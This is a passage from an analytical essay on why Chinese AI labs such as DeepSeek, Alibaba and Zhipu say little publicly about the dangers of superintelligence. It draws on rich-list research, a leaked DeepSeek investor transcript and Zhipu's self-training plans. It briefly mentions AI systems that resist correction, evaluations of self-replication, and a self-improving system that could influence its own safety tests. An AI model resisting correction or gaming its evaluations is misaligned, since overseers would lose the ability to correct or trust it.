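- If fear of officials is the cause, founders should be quieter when they are more exposed to officials, and they should relax after the state reassures them.
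- If fear of competitors is the cause, companies should guard their methods most closely and talk freely about anything that rivals cannot use.

Researchers in finance and accounting have studied related questions for two decades, mostly without any interest in AI.

### The price of being on a rich list

Much of this research uses the Hurun Rich List, a yearly ranking of China's wealthiest people that began in 1999. People do not apply to be listed and may not want to be. Publication makes owners more visible even if they say nothing, so researchers can compare what happens to them and their companies with what happens to others.

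Oliver Rui, a finance professor, and two colleagues took the top 50 names on the list for each year from 1999 to 2007. They found 117 listed companies that these people controlled, of which 59 traded in mainland China, 46 in Hong Kong and 12 in the United States. *Price of being billionaire in China* (Rui, 2012) reports that the authorities charged, investigated or arrested 16.95% of the entrepreneurs after they appeared on the list, compared with 6.84% of other entrepreneurs over the same period. The companies' market value fell significantly over the three years after the listing, and the companies tended to understate their profits to avoid attention. The published version, *Paragon or pariah* (Firth, He and colleagues, 2014), adds that their government subsidies fell. The effects were strongest in industries where profits depend on official favours, and milder for owners who gave to charity.

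The difference between 16.95% and 6.84% is large, but the list cannot explain all of it. The 50 richest people in a country have bigger businesses than other entrepreneurs and probably more deals worth investigating, so some would have attracted prosecutors' attention even without a published ranking.

Rui favours a cultural explanation. Mainland investors treated an owner's appearance on the list as bad news and American investors treated it as good news, with investors in Hong Kong in between. He links this to "Confucian egalitarianism", a resentment of the rich, and cites a People's Daily poll in which 69% of respondents viewed the rich badly or very badly. The comparison is clever because all the owners answered to the same Chinese officials wherever their shares traded. However, only 12 of the companies traded in America, and companies that choose to trade there may differ from the rest.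 Rui also writes that public pressure led the government to investigate people on the list more closely, so on his account resentment leads to official punishment.

Luo and Chong (2016), in *Entrepreneurial Activities and Institutional Environment in China*, counted 15 convictions among the 213 people on the Forbes list for 1999 to 2002. They also measured how far each company's share price departed from its expected path between 30 trading days before publication and 30 days after. The average was a loss of 1.09%, but individual results ranged from a loss of 50% to a gain of 51%, so the average is a poor guide to what any one owner could expect.

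Luo and Chong also found that companies based in provinces with more capable governments did better after the list came out. In 2001 and 2002, when the public had turned against the people on the list, this advantage shrank or reversed, which Luo and Chong attribute to more effective investigations in those provinces. Since the proverbs are the same across provinces, shared values alone cannot explain why the harm from visibility depended on local government. Forbes bought its early list from Rupert Hoogewerf, who compiled the Hurun ranking, so many of the same people must appear in both Luo and Chong's sample and Rui's. Their work is therefore not a fully independent check on Rui's.

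The accounting researchers Donghui Wu and Qing Ye came closer to isolating the effect of visibility. They studied how auditors treated 126 public companies between 1999 and 2012. Auditors check a company's accounts and can lose their reputations if they miss a fraud. After an owner joined the Hurun Rich List, auditors charged about 8% more, according to CUHK Business School's *The Audit Cost of Being on China’s Hurun Rich List*, and the severity of their formal objections to the accounts rose by 6.3%. Auditors have no obvious reason to care whether a client is modest, so their fees are a fair measure of the danger they see in publicity.

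Wu and Ye (2020), in *Public Attention and Auditor Behavior*, also compared owners by rank. Those who entered the top 200 for the first time saw a sharp rise in hostile press coverage and regulatory action, but those who entered at lower ranks did not. This suggests that the attention caused the harm, although people in the top 200 are richer as well as more newsworthy. Wu and Ye treat the harm as a political cost, a loss a company suffers when public attention leads to government action.

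Local media call the ranking the "slaughter list", which recalls the proverb about the pig. But when the press did not turn hostile to an owner on the list, probably because the public saw the owner as a hero, auditors were no stricter and charged no more. If the same holds today, a founder whom the public admires for catching up with America should face less risk from publicity than a property developer, and the norm would be weakest for the people whose silence it is supposed to explain.

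All of these studies measure the harm that comes from being visibly rich, and most of their data predate the modern AI industry. None of them covers the harm that comes from making large claims, for which the evidence is still a handful of cases like those of Ma and Wang Xing.

### Quiet gifts and hidden profits

More than half of Chinese companies that give to charity leave the gifts out of their social responsibility reports, according to Singapore Management University's account of a lecture by the management scholar Heli Wang. Her research covered 1,530 Chinese firms from 2009 to 2015. At first sight, the omissions look like modesty, which should make companies especially quiet about their good deeds.

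But modesty does not explain which firms kept quiet. Wang, Jia and Zhang (2021), in *Good deeds done in silence*, found that firms were more likely to hide their gifts when they underpaid their employees or investors. Underpaid workers may resent learning that their employer has made a large donation. The link was weaker in firms that spent more on research and development and in those with more institutional shareholders, whom Wang and her colleagues consider more patient. Quiet giving also occurs outside China. American fundraising consultants reported many substantial unannounced gifts during the recession of 2009.

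*Corporate social responsibility communication of Chinese corporations in China*, a content analysis of corporate websites, gives another reason to doubt that Chinese companies have a fixed national style. It found that Chinese and global companies in China were becoming more alike in how they presented their social responsibility work, as Chinese companies gradually adopted the Western model and Western companies began to borrow Chinese concepts.

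In *Keep silent and make money*, Li, Selover and Stein (2011) used China's industrial census and found that manufacturers pushed their reported profits towards zero. In interviews for China Brief, business people and accountants told Shaomin Li and a colleague that a tiny profit is the safest to report, because high profits attract envy and official attention, and big losses can trigger an audit. Unlisted companies also report low profits to pay less tax.

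Li and colleagues found more profit-hiding in state-owned firms, in firms that answered to higher levels of government and in regions with freer markets. This pattern does not fit neatly with the apparent explanation, fear of the state. If private owners' fear of officials were the main cause, private firms should have hidden the most. Secrecy about profits also differs from keeping a low profile, since a company can hide its profits while advertising widely.

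Lu, Shin and Zhang's *Financial Reporting and Disclosure Practices in China* (2023) provides the most direct evidence on motives. In February 2017 they sent a questionnaire to 2,094 board secretaries, the officers responsible for disclosure at Chinese listed companies, and received 207 valid replies. One question was what a company gains by limiting the financial information it volunteers.

| Benefit of saying less | Agree | Disagree |
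|---|---|---|
| Protects company secrets or competitive position | 67.6% | 7.3% |
| Avoids a precedent that is hard to keep up | 40.1% | 14.0% |
| Avoids scrutiny by shareholders and bondholders | 30.0% | 22.7% |
| Avoids lawsuits if forecasts prove wrong | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Avoids scrutiny by regulators | 21.7% | 30.9% |

Among respondents' reasons for withholding information, competition ranked first and regulators last, which weakens the case that Chinese corporate silence comes mainly from fear of the state. Respondents also saw value in publicity, and 86% agreed that volunteering information builds a reputation for transparency.

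There are reasons to discount the result. People who fear the authorities may not admit it, even in an anonymous questionnaire. Lu and colleagues ran a second survey in 2020 with added answers about the government and saw no sign of such bias, but they say they cannot rule it out. They also suggest that the "secrets" may include a company's relationships with officials and other important partners, which would make the commercial answer partly political. The first survey also took place more than three years before regulators stopped Ant's listing, and a board secretary asked in 2021 might have ranked regulators higher.

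This research supports a narrower premise than the cultural explanation starts from. In China, public resentment and official action have both helped make visible wealth a disadvantage. There is much less evidence of a general norm against speaking publicly, and companies have often kept quiet for business reasons that would also apply in the United States.

### The symposium of February 2025

If fear of the state sustains the norm, a strong public sign of approval should weaken it. Xi Jinping gave one on 17 February 2025, when he addressed private entrepreneurs in Beijing. Three other senior leaders attended, including Premier Li Qiang, according to Xinhua's *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025). It was the first such meeting in six years, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025), and it came as legislators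 were considering a law to give private companies equal legal status with public ones.

RIETI, a Japanese research institute, counts 31 entrepreneurs invited to the symposium, many of them founders of companies in fields such as AI, semiconductors and robotics. State television showed Xi shaking hands with Liang Wenfeng. The headline of the official account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*, was that the time was right for private entrepreneurs to thrive. But Xi also urged them to unify their thoughts, as China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* notes, so this encouragement did not amount to permission to speak freely.

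Ma's presence was also a mixed signal, since he sat in the front row and shook Xi's hand but did not speak. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, took his presence as proof of his rehabilitation and credited him with keeping a low profile and not complaining in public about his treatment. Another founder could reasonably conclude that the state had forgiven Ma because he had kept quiet.

Pettis (2025), an economist at Carnegie China, expected such meetings to produce little beyond "a surge in hopeful articles" unless the government also did more to support demand. He was writing about the economy, but his doubt also applies to whether founders can speak more freely. A handshake is easy for the state to offer, and officials can go back to punishing founders whenever they choose.

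A proper test would compare how many interviews and speeches founders gave before and after the meeting. The available evidence is thinner and mixed. In 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud all received the foreign visitors, who felt they were part of the companies' overseas marketing. But Liang remained so hard to photograph that in July 2026 readers of Yao's publication were complaining about the same old pictures. The visitors also heard that the internet regulator was leaving AI companies fairly free for now. According to Lingua Sinica, the industry's working assumption is that companies should do as much as possible "before they get a tap on the shoulder".

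## DeepSeek, where the work is meant to be the message

DeepSeek fits the cultural explanation better than any other leading Chinese lab. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, avoids publicity, and the company presents itself mainly through detailed technical papers and models that anyone can download. If a low-profile norm keeps any Chinese lab quiet about superintelligence, it should be DeepSeek. Liang also spoke to investors for almost four hours in a meeting he expected to stay private, and a leaked record of it lets readers compare his public manner with what he says in private.

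### A founder who seldom speaks

Liang comes from quantitative finance, where computers choose investments by mathematical rules. He co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile republished by Fidelity. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023.

Liang gave his first public interview in May 2023, after more than a decade in business. 暗涌Waves published it as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) and interviewed him again in July 2024. The introduction to the second interview, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, describes his "low-key style" of spending his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions like any other researcher. Both interviews came before January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model made him famous. He has had little contact with the press since then. Reuters requested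 an interview that month, got no reply, and relied on the two earlier ones. DeepSeek's office has no sign outside, and only a couple of photographs of Liang circulate online, according to Feng (2026) of the South China Morning Post.

He was always open about his ambition, though. When High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build a large AI model, it quoted advice it attributed to the film director François Truffaut: "Be insanely ambitious, and insanely sincere."

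Some observers see Liang as typical. According to a commentary on the news site OODA Loop about the leaked meeting, Chinese AI founders tend to avoid the media and put all their energy into building models. But Lily Yu, who conducted the 2024 interview, called DeepSeek the most discreet of China's seven large-model start-ups. If she was right, DeepSeek's behaviour is poor evidence about how the other six behave.

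### How a paper and a model communicate competence

DeepSeek's V2 model, released in May 2024, shows how a company can build a reputation without giving speeches. The accompanying paper described a new design for attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. The design needed only 5% to 13% as much memory as the most common method. DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process), about one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

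These claims were harder to doubt than a press release because DeepSeek also released the model's weights. Other engineers could run the model, measure how much memory it used and judge its answers for themselves. They could also borrow the methods. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, used DeepSeek's training settings for his own models. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba soon cut their prices.

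This makes the release a costly signal, an act that informs others because those who lack the quality it shows would lose too much by faking it. A weak lab can easily announce a breakthrough, but if it publishes a paper and weights that don't match, other engineers will expose it within days. Liang seems to want people to check. In the leaked record, he says he hopes others will reproduce DeepSeek's results and that he will explain how if they get stuck. In an earlier interview, he said that a company that shares its work this way "will have soft power".

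DeepSeek also uses this approach for business results. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, it published an analysis in February 2025 that put R1's average daily earnings at $562,027, with a profit margin of 545%. Those earnings came from DeepSeek's API, the paid service through which other companies' software uses its models. DeepSeek volunteered these figures, which suggests that it isn't strictly averse to attention.

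Papers and weights are much less informative about a lab's intentions. Suppose two labs train their models in the same way, but one would stop if a model began to resist correction and the other would continue. They could publish identical papers and weights, and an outsider could not tell the labs apart by testing the models.

A plan for controlling superintelligence is even harder to convey in this way, because it concerns systems that nobody has built, with no weights to download or performance to measure. A lab that communicates only through finished work will therefore tend to leave the subject out, even if its staff think about it. This argument supports the cultural explanation better than an appeal to modesty does, because it depends only on a habit that DeepSeek clearly has. Still, a lab with this habit can publish some safety research as finished work, such as methods for detecting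 deception in a model.

### Where the leaked record comes from

On 20 May 2026, as DeepSeek was raising money from outsiders for the first time, Liang spoke online to investors for about 3 hours and 44 minutes. According to the newsletter writer Linas, the company raised roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from Tencent, the battery maker CATL, JD.com, NetEase and Liang himself, who put in about 20 billion yuan.

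A 42-page PDF of a purported transcript began circulating in China on the evening of 22 July. Software had apparently transcribed the recording without separating the speakers, and later copies include their names. The financial site Gelonghui hosts one such copy, with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Momentum Works, which covers Asia's digital economy, attached a similar warning to its translation of 13 questions and answers.

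There are good reasons to think the meeting took place and the record broadly reflects it. One investing institution reportedly vouched for the document. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described a "four-hour meeting" with investors more than a month before the PDF appeared. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg separately reported that Liang had promised investors he would keep developing open-source models while pursuing AGI. Linas also claims to have compared an English transcription of the audio with the Chinese text.

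The exact wording is less reliable. When Liang compares DeepSeek's reasons for openness with a rival's, a one-character difference between two copies changes his opinion of the rival. In Gelonghui's copy, the rival's name is masked and its openness feels "forced" (被迫). 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) names the rival as Zhipu and has "chased" (被追) instead.

Other errors affect the technical content. Where Liang appears to say that DeepSeek will tackle "general intelligence" only after an earlier problem, "general" is probably a mistake for "embodied". Momentum Works translates it as "general", but Liang calls this later step tiring and labour-intensive, which is how he describes robotics elsewhere in the meeting. When an investor asks about reaching the level of "Office" and "MIS", the words are likely garbled versions of Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models. Momentum Works explains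 "MIS" as DeepSeek's own training software, but it would be odd to ask about DeepSeek catching up with that.

An argument that depends on a single word in the record is therefore risky. Asking which subjects did and did not come up in four hours is much safer.

### An unwritten vision and a strategy of restraint

Liang told the investors that a company's vision lies in what it does, not in a slogan on the wall. DeepSeek has never written its vision down, and he accepts that each employee may understand it a little differently. The company sets no performance targets, and he tries to keep assigned work below half of each person's time so that researchers can follow their own ideas.

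This could almost be a definition of the low-profile norm. Liang seems to embody a Chinese business tradition, but he credits this idea to an American executive, the former General Electric head Jack Welch, whom he admired about twenty years ago.

An unwritten vision can work among a few dozen people who know one another. It is less useful for safety, because outsiders have no text to hold the company to. Liang conceded that DeepSeek had grown too large to operate without formal departments, some of which would need a strict hierarchy. The risk policy DeepSeek published in December 2026 is the kind of written rule it previously did without.

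Liang also talks a great deal about restraint (克制), by which he means that DeepSeek should not try to take too much of the profit. He does not mean caution about building dangerous AI, as someone who follows the American debate may assume. DeepSeek prices its API to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months, although he thinks it could double the price without losing much business. When users flooded in after R1, DeepSeek did not try to use them to build another ByteDance or Tencent.

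Liang justifies this policy by imagining that AI grows to a fifth of the economy and one company aims to take 5% of humanity's GDP. A rival content with 1% would beat it, and another that wants only 0.1% would beat that rival, and so on until the share is too small for a company to survive on. Liang thinks wanting too much hurts a company even before it has earned anything, because others will resist it. In his view, OpenAI made this mistake by believing it could monopolise the market.

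"For me, restraint is a strategy," he says. He gives up smaller prizes so that DeepSeek can concentrate on the largest, AGI, and have a better chance of achieving it. This kind of restraint would not give DeepSeek a reason to slow down if its models became dangerous.

Liang's reasoning about open weights has a similar gap. He expects to release even DeepSeek's strongest model because he sees no necessary benefit in keeping it closed. He considers the commercial objection that other companies could host DeepSeek's models and undercut it, and replies that they cannot match its costs. But someone privately worried about misuse could name at least one benefit, that the developer can still withdraw a closed model. Seven months later, DeepSeek's risk policy set conditions for such releases. Perhaps the company had changed its mind, or perhaps some of its staff were already thinking about misuse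 when Liang spoke to investors.

### The path to AI that develops its successor

Liang describes AI progress as a staircase on which each step depends on the ones before. The first step was language models. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The step for 2026 is agents, which carry out longer tasks by using software and other tools. He expects agents to reach a limit too, and thinks the next step is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training.

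He uses an office example to explain why AI needs to learn on the job. A new employee spends about two months getting to know the company. After that, a manager can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over" and the employee will know who Xiao Wang is and where to find him. Today's AI needs all this background in its instructions, and nobody can write everything down. He thinks an AI that could learn as the employee does could replace everyone. He admits that DeepSeek has not found a working method, and he does not think anyone else has either.

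Liang calls the stage after continual learning the singularity, though he thinks the word is misleading. A model that keeps learning could do everything people can do, including research, so it could develop its own next version. He expects this to happen gradually. When an investor asked whether there would be a critical point, he said no, but that progress would be "non-linear" because AI can speed up AI research.

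Liang says each new DeepSeek model is meant first to help the company's own staff build the next one, and only then to be useful to customers. The models cannot do the research alone yet. Robots come last on his list because he would like AI to do most of the work of developing them. If AI could develop its own successor first, people would not have to build embodied intelligence themselves, and the robots could later design better robots. He likes this order because his staff would not need to work overtime.

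This is recursive self-improvement, and American labs that discuss it usually also ask how people would keep control of the result. Liang discusses only the labour it would save. He comes closest to discussing superintelligence when he replies to an investor who asked whether AI could go beyond all human knowledge. He thinks it can, and points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played a move that no human had seen before. He adds that AI may have an upper limit, but that nobody can see it at present.

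His belief in gradual progress might explain why he is not alarmed, since slow change would give people time to notice and correct problems, but he doesn't make this argument himself. He also gives no date for AGI. When asked how long it would take, he says Chinese models may match foreign ones within a year or two, but that this would not yet be AGI.

### Safety, risk and control in the meeting

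ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI "never come up" in the four hours, and the full Chinese text on Gelonghui supports this. The table lists the places where a reader might expect the subject to appear.

| Subject | What Liang and the others discuss |
|---|---|
| Safety or security (*anquan*) | Nothing |
| Risk | Whether investments pay back, whether DeepSeek might fail to reach AGI, and whether staff might leave |
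| Control | Keeping costs down |
| Loss of control, or making an AI's aims match its developers' | Nothing |
| AI regulation | Nothing |
| Errors by the model | Hallucination (confident false answers), which Liang treats as a product problem and not a priority |
| Sensitive information | The host asks the investors not to pass on figures such as the number of chips |

Liang says DeepSeek's only core interest is keeping its team together. He sees losing people as the biggest risk, and he thinks the share options from the funding round have greatly reduced it. As long as everyone stays, he says, the company is certain to achieve AGI and there is basically no risk apart from delays. He is talking about the risk that DeepSeek will fail, and never considers that it might succeed and then be unable to control what it has built.

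### What the private record implies

The cultural explanation implies that Liang would discuss the dangers of superintelligence more freely in private than in public. The closed meeting gave him several natural openings to do so: the case for closed weights, the company's biggest risk, and a model that develops its successor. He also spoke of the gap between DeepSeek's models and a large unreleased one, apparently Anthropic's, but nobody at the meeting asked why its maker had held it back.

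Liang was also not especially careful that day. He told the investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. The host later reminded everyone that Liang had shared sensitive information, but even after that Liang said DeepSeek could buy some "non-compliant" chips. A general remark about keeping advanced AI under control would surely have been less dangerous, so it is hard to argue that he left out safety simply because he was afraid of delicate subjects.

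But a founder is unlikely to reveal his fears at a funding meeting. Investors mostly wanted to know about chips, prices and profits, and Liang needed their money and their confidence. He may not have considered the meeting private, since Liu reports that more than a hundred institutions were involved in the financing. A state AI investment fund also backed DeepSeek in that round, and if its representatives were listening, Liang might have chosen some of his words as carefully as he would have in public. The investors also typed questions into a chat window, and near the end he said that he could no longer see some of them, which could have included one about safety.

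It is difficult to tell how unusual Liang's omission was without similar records from Anthropic or OpenAI. American founders who publish essays about the end of humanity may well leave the subject out when asking for billions of dollars.

Even so, the record makes it less likely that Liang has a developed view of the dangers of superintelligence and keeps it to himself out of modesty, as the cultural explanation suggests. He had nearly four hours with a friendly audience, and the discussion covered self-improving AI, but his worries were about staff and chips. The simplest reading is that the dangers were not prominent in his thinking in May 2026. If so, the low-profile norm could explain why he gives so few interviews, but he would probably have had little to say about controlling superintelligence even if he had given more.

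### An unpublished evaluation and a pessimistic researcher

Liang's silence is a much weaker guide to what his company does. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an anonymous source, reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for severe dangers from the most capable systems, known as frontier risks, including the models' ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results.

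If that report is right, DeepSeek had done some of the work that outsiders look for, and Liang did not mention it to his investors eight months later. The private record would then be missing at least one piece of safety work, and perhaps others. The evaluation is also the best evidence that DeepSeek has done substantive safety work that it does not discuss publicly.

It is less clear that the low-profile norm kept DeepSeek from publishing the results, since a table on self-replication would have been no more boastful than the jailbreaking rate it did publish. The company may have feared the reaction to a bad result, or it may have reported the findings to officials and seen no reason to tell anyone else.

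A public talk by Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the company is quiet because it wants its work to be the message. In November 2025 he spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a government-backed event. He was very positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He warned that AI could take over much of people's work within 10 to 20 years and said technology companies should help defend society against the consequences.

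If a norm suppressed worries in public, people at DeepSeek should have sounded anxious in private and calm in public. Instead, Chen, a researcher, was anxious in front of an international audience, and six months later Liang, the founder, was calm in private. They are different people, so their statements don't contradict each other, and Chen was talking about jobs and social disruption, not about losing control of AI. But DeepSeek evidently did not prevent an employee from speaking gloomily about its own industry in public. Its quietness may owe more to Liang's habits than to a company-wide rule.

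### How DeepSeek reacted to the leak

DeepSeek neither confirmed the record nor corrected it. Within days of the PDF's appearance, the company told would-be investors it was suspending its second funding round, Fortune reports. Early talks had reportedly valued DeepSeek at about $70 billion. According to ChinaTalk, Liang was reportedly furious and also delayed plans to list the company on the stock market.

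If the leak was really the reason, this was an expensive way to respond to unwanted attention. It may show that Liang takes a low profile very seriously, but a founder who loved publicity might have done the same. Liang also had ordinary reasons to be angry, because somebody he had trusted had passed on the PDF, which contained his chip numbers, his revenue hopes, his opinion of a competitor and the remark about non-compliant chips.

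The Chinese public punished Liang much less than one would expect under a low-profile norm. Feng reports that the transcripts went viral and that people admired what they read, in a culture that values humility and discipline. By then Liang was richer than either Altman or Amodei, according to ChinaTalk, and research on rich lists suggests that such wealth would draw some resentment. He may have escaped it for the same reason that auditors didn't charge higher fees to owners whom the press treated as heroes.

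## Chinese firms that make grand claims

Several of DeepSeek's rivals do not keep a low profile. Alibaba's chief executive has promised AI beyond human ability at his company's conference, and Zhipu has raised billions from investors for a model that will help train its successor. These companies are evidence against the premise that China's frontier labs follow the low-profile norm. They also allow a sharper test of whether executives who make grand claims mention the dangers.

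### Alibaba's road to superintelligence

Eddie Wu gave the boldest of these speeches, "The Path Toward ASI", on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba's annual technology conference in Hangzhou. According to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and that AI will develop beyond it.

Wu expects three stages. In the first, models learned from text on the internet. In the second, which he thinks has begun, AI assists people by using software tools and writing code. In the third, AI surpasses people. To reach that stage, it needs raw data from the physical world, because most of its data today is people's summaries. A car company's chief executive plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, but Wu thinks an AI with all the data from the vehicles could design a far better car. The AI also has to improve itself by building its own training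 infrastructure and upgrading its own architecture. Once it crosses that "singularity", he says, progress will speed up beyond imagination.

Wu, the head of one of China's largest companies, is describing recursive self-improvement that ends in superintelligence. He also raises the question that worries American labs, which is how people will coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. He answers, "We are optimistic about the future." He then describes programmers who give one instruction and have a finished system by morning. He imagines a world with more agents and robots than people, but never considers that they might stop following instructions. The closest he comes to naming a risk is saying that the usual way of running models today does not do enough for privacy.

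Much of the speech is also a sales pitch. Wu predicts that only five or six giant cloud platforms will be able to supply the necessary computing power. He presents Alibaba's cloud business as one of the world's leaders and promises to spend more than 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on AI infrastructure. An audience that believes in superintelligence will find this spending easier to accept. Wu may well have believed what he said, but he had little reason to raise doubts among customers and shareholders.

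*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, by the newsletter writer afraw (2025), describes Wu as a reserved engineer who rarely speaks in public and is nicknamed "Alibaba's most mysterious Arhat", after the Buddhist saints. A founder's reserve is evidently a poor guide to what his company will claim. According to afraw, large Chinese companies stopped offering grand visions after the state halted Ant's listing in 2020, and DeepSeek's success later restored the industry's confidence. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests that the norm of keeping a low profile depends more on political conditions than on inherited values.

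On 7 November 2025, Wu again described stages of AI that end in superintelligence, this time at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as Zhang (2025) reports for the news site TMTPost.

### Zhipu's self-training model

Zhipu's founder, the Tsinghua University professor Tang Jie, is just as open about his ambitions. His letter to employees of 8 January 2026, the day the company listed in Hong Kong, appears in *智谱上市首日，唐杰发内部信：即将推出GLM* (陈, 2026). In it, he calls making machines think like people the company's only goal. He admits that nobody, including Zhipu, can define AGI exactly or say how to build it. His four priorities for 2026 were all about making models more capable: the GLM-5 model, a new model architecture, better reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and models that keep learning after training.

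Six months later, in July 2026, Tang announced a "Touch High" plan that put AGI research ahead of short-term profit and, this time, included safety among its priorities. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. The first three priorities were long tasks, autonomous agents and "fully self-training" models. The fourth was "extreme safety governance" according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), or "ultimate security governance" according to The Standard.

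The two translations differ as one would expect if Tang wrote *anquan*, but the details suggest that he meant more than censorship or protection from hackers. The Standard describes constraints that would scale with the model's abilities. TechNode reports that Tang also called mechanistic interpretability a major direction for safety research. This field studies the internal workings behind a model's decisions, which a company doesn't need to understand to keep a chatbot from discussing Taiwan.

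Tang's letter comes closer to a superintelligence safety statement than Wu's speech does. It still falls short, because he was writing to his staff and neither outlet reports that he described what might go wrong.

In September Zhipu explained what "fully self-training" means. According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, the company told the Hong Kong exchange that the next GLM model would train inside environments built by the previous one, forming a loop of recursive self-improvement. The loop has three parts:

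- Data: models play against and review one another to produce training material, with people checking samples.
- Environments: agents turn real tasks into exercises, attempt them, and write the programs that check the answers.
- Infrastructure: the model helps improve the software on which it trains and runs.

Tang published an example of the third part on 17 September. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes how GLM-5.3-Flash spent two weeks improving the system that serves it to users, which runs on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The system's throughput, the amount of work it does in a given time, roughly tripled.

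The agent could easily write the code, but it got stuck because a report such as "throughput fell by 20%" did not show what had gone wrong. The engineers gave it quick tests that showed whether a calculation was correct, where time was being spent and which option worked best under which conditions. The agent used these tests to find a fault that was slowing data transfer, and cut the transfer overhead from over 30% to under 1%. Yicai adds that every task an agent completes this way can be used to train its successor.

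In the same post as the grand claim, Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop" already existed. He said people still set the goals, build the feedback environments and review every high-risk change. His remark about human control describes how Zhipu works now, but 凤凰网 reports no promise to keep the human review as the loop grows.

### Tencent, Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance

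The evidence on Tencent is weaker. The description of recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea" comes second-hand, from a post by Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs). The phrase could mean that self-improvement is obvious and will work, or that people make too much fuss about it, so it deserves little weight.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was clearer about his aims at a company event in Beijing on 5 June 2026. Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, said that what mattered most was "establishing a long-term, AGI-based organization in China". According to the transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026), he wants the organization to balance solid model training, useful products and research into new methods, but he does not include safety among these three aims.

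Yao also praised Tencent's "low-ego" culture as vital to building an organisation of this kind, and evidently saw no conflict between that culture and a very ambitious goal. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* reports that local authorities co-hosted the event and senior Beijing officials took part. He was therefore not hiding the goal from the state either.

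Martin Chorzempa summarized Moonshot's goal to Thompson as "AGI and globalization". This account is also second-hand, and it does not show what Moonshot said about safety when it declared the goal. But modesty is an odd explanation for Moonshot's silence, because its technicians told foreign visitors that safety research was overrated.

CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes two more cases. In an article called "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", MiniMax's researchers claimed that their model could build up skills while running training experiments and feed the experience back into its own learning. In September 2026 researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, among others, published "The Last AI Built by Humans".

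The title is unusually immodest for a technical paper. The researchers set out five stages, from an AI that carries out improvements designed by engineers to one that keeps refining the methods used to improve AI. They also called for strict safeguards, including verified test environments to ensure that each update is safe and beneficial before deployment.

This is a joint research paper, so it does not commit ByteDance to anything, but it shows that Chinese researchers can discuss self-improvement and safety in the same document. Their safeguard looks weakest at the last stage, because a system that can rewrite the methods of improvement might also be able to influence the tests.

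### Product launches and prophecies

Loud publicity is common elsewhere in the Chinese technology industry. Richard Yu, the public face of Huawei's phones, has called its products "far ahead" (遥遥领先) so often that the phrase became a joke on the Chinese internet. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, presents its phones and cars in long, theatrical launches. In December 2023, before Xiaomi had sold a single car, he said it aimed to become one of the world's five largest carmakers within 15 to 20 years. Smaller boasts are common too. afraw came across a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" from the appliance maker Midea that looked like any other air conditioner.

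Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, avoided the press for most of his career while his company advertised loudly. The low-profile norm may therefore apply far more to founders than to their products. If so, we can infer very little from it about what a company's official documents leave out.

Still, boasting about a phone differs from making claims about the future of humanity. Buyers and reviewers can quickly check claims about a phone, but nobody can check a prediction about superintelligence for years. Making such a prediction also means claiming authority over questions well beyond engineering, such as what people will do all day and who will be in charge. In China, the Communist Party expects to settle those questions itself. The examples of Huawei and Xiaomi therefore show that Chinese business tolerates boasts about products, but not that it tolerates grand predictions about the future.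 Wu's speech is better evidence of that, although he too kept returning to a product, his company's cloud service.

### What a stock-market listing brings out

Listed companies must publish information about themselves even if their founders decline interviews. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required each to publish a prospectus describing its business and risks, and later to report its results and say how it would use any new money it raised. If modesty were the only reason the firms didn't publicize their safety plans, these required documents would be a natural place for those plans to appear.

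The test has a weakness, because these rules exist to protect investors. A company has to warn of lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but it has no obvious duty to explain how superintelligence could harm people who own no shares. A prospectus that doesn't mention such harm would therefore be only weak evidence that the directors had never considered it.

It is more informative to look at what Zhipu chose to promote. The company is listed as Knowledge Atlas, and in a filing of March 2026 Knowledge Atlas claimed to have taken the lead in turning AI from a code generator into a "digital engineer" that plans, tests and improves its own work. Six months later it announced a sale of shares and convertible bonds that it expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion after costs. 量子位 gives the planned uses:

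| Use of the money | Share | Amount (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| Next GLM model, "fully self-training" and computing infrastructure | 60% | 23.5 billion |
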